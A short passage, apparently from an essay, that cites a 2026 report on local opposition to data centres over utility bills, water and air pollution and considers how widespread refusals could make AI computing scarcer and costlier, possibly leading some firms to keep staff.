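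*Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) reports that opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the voters were mostly not rejecting AI itself. A town that turns a data centre away avoids those problems, and its residents and employers can still use AI that runs elsewhere. If enough towns refuse, computing power could become scarcer and AI more expensive, which would give some firms a reason to keep staff who can work without it, though a company that has already let those staff go would just pay more.
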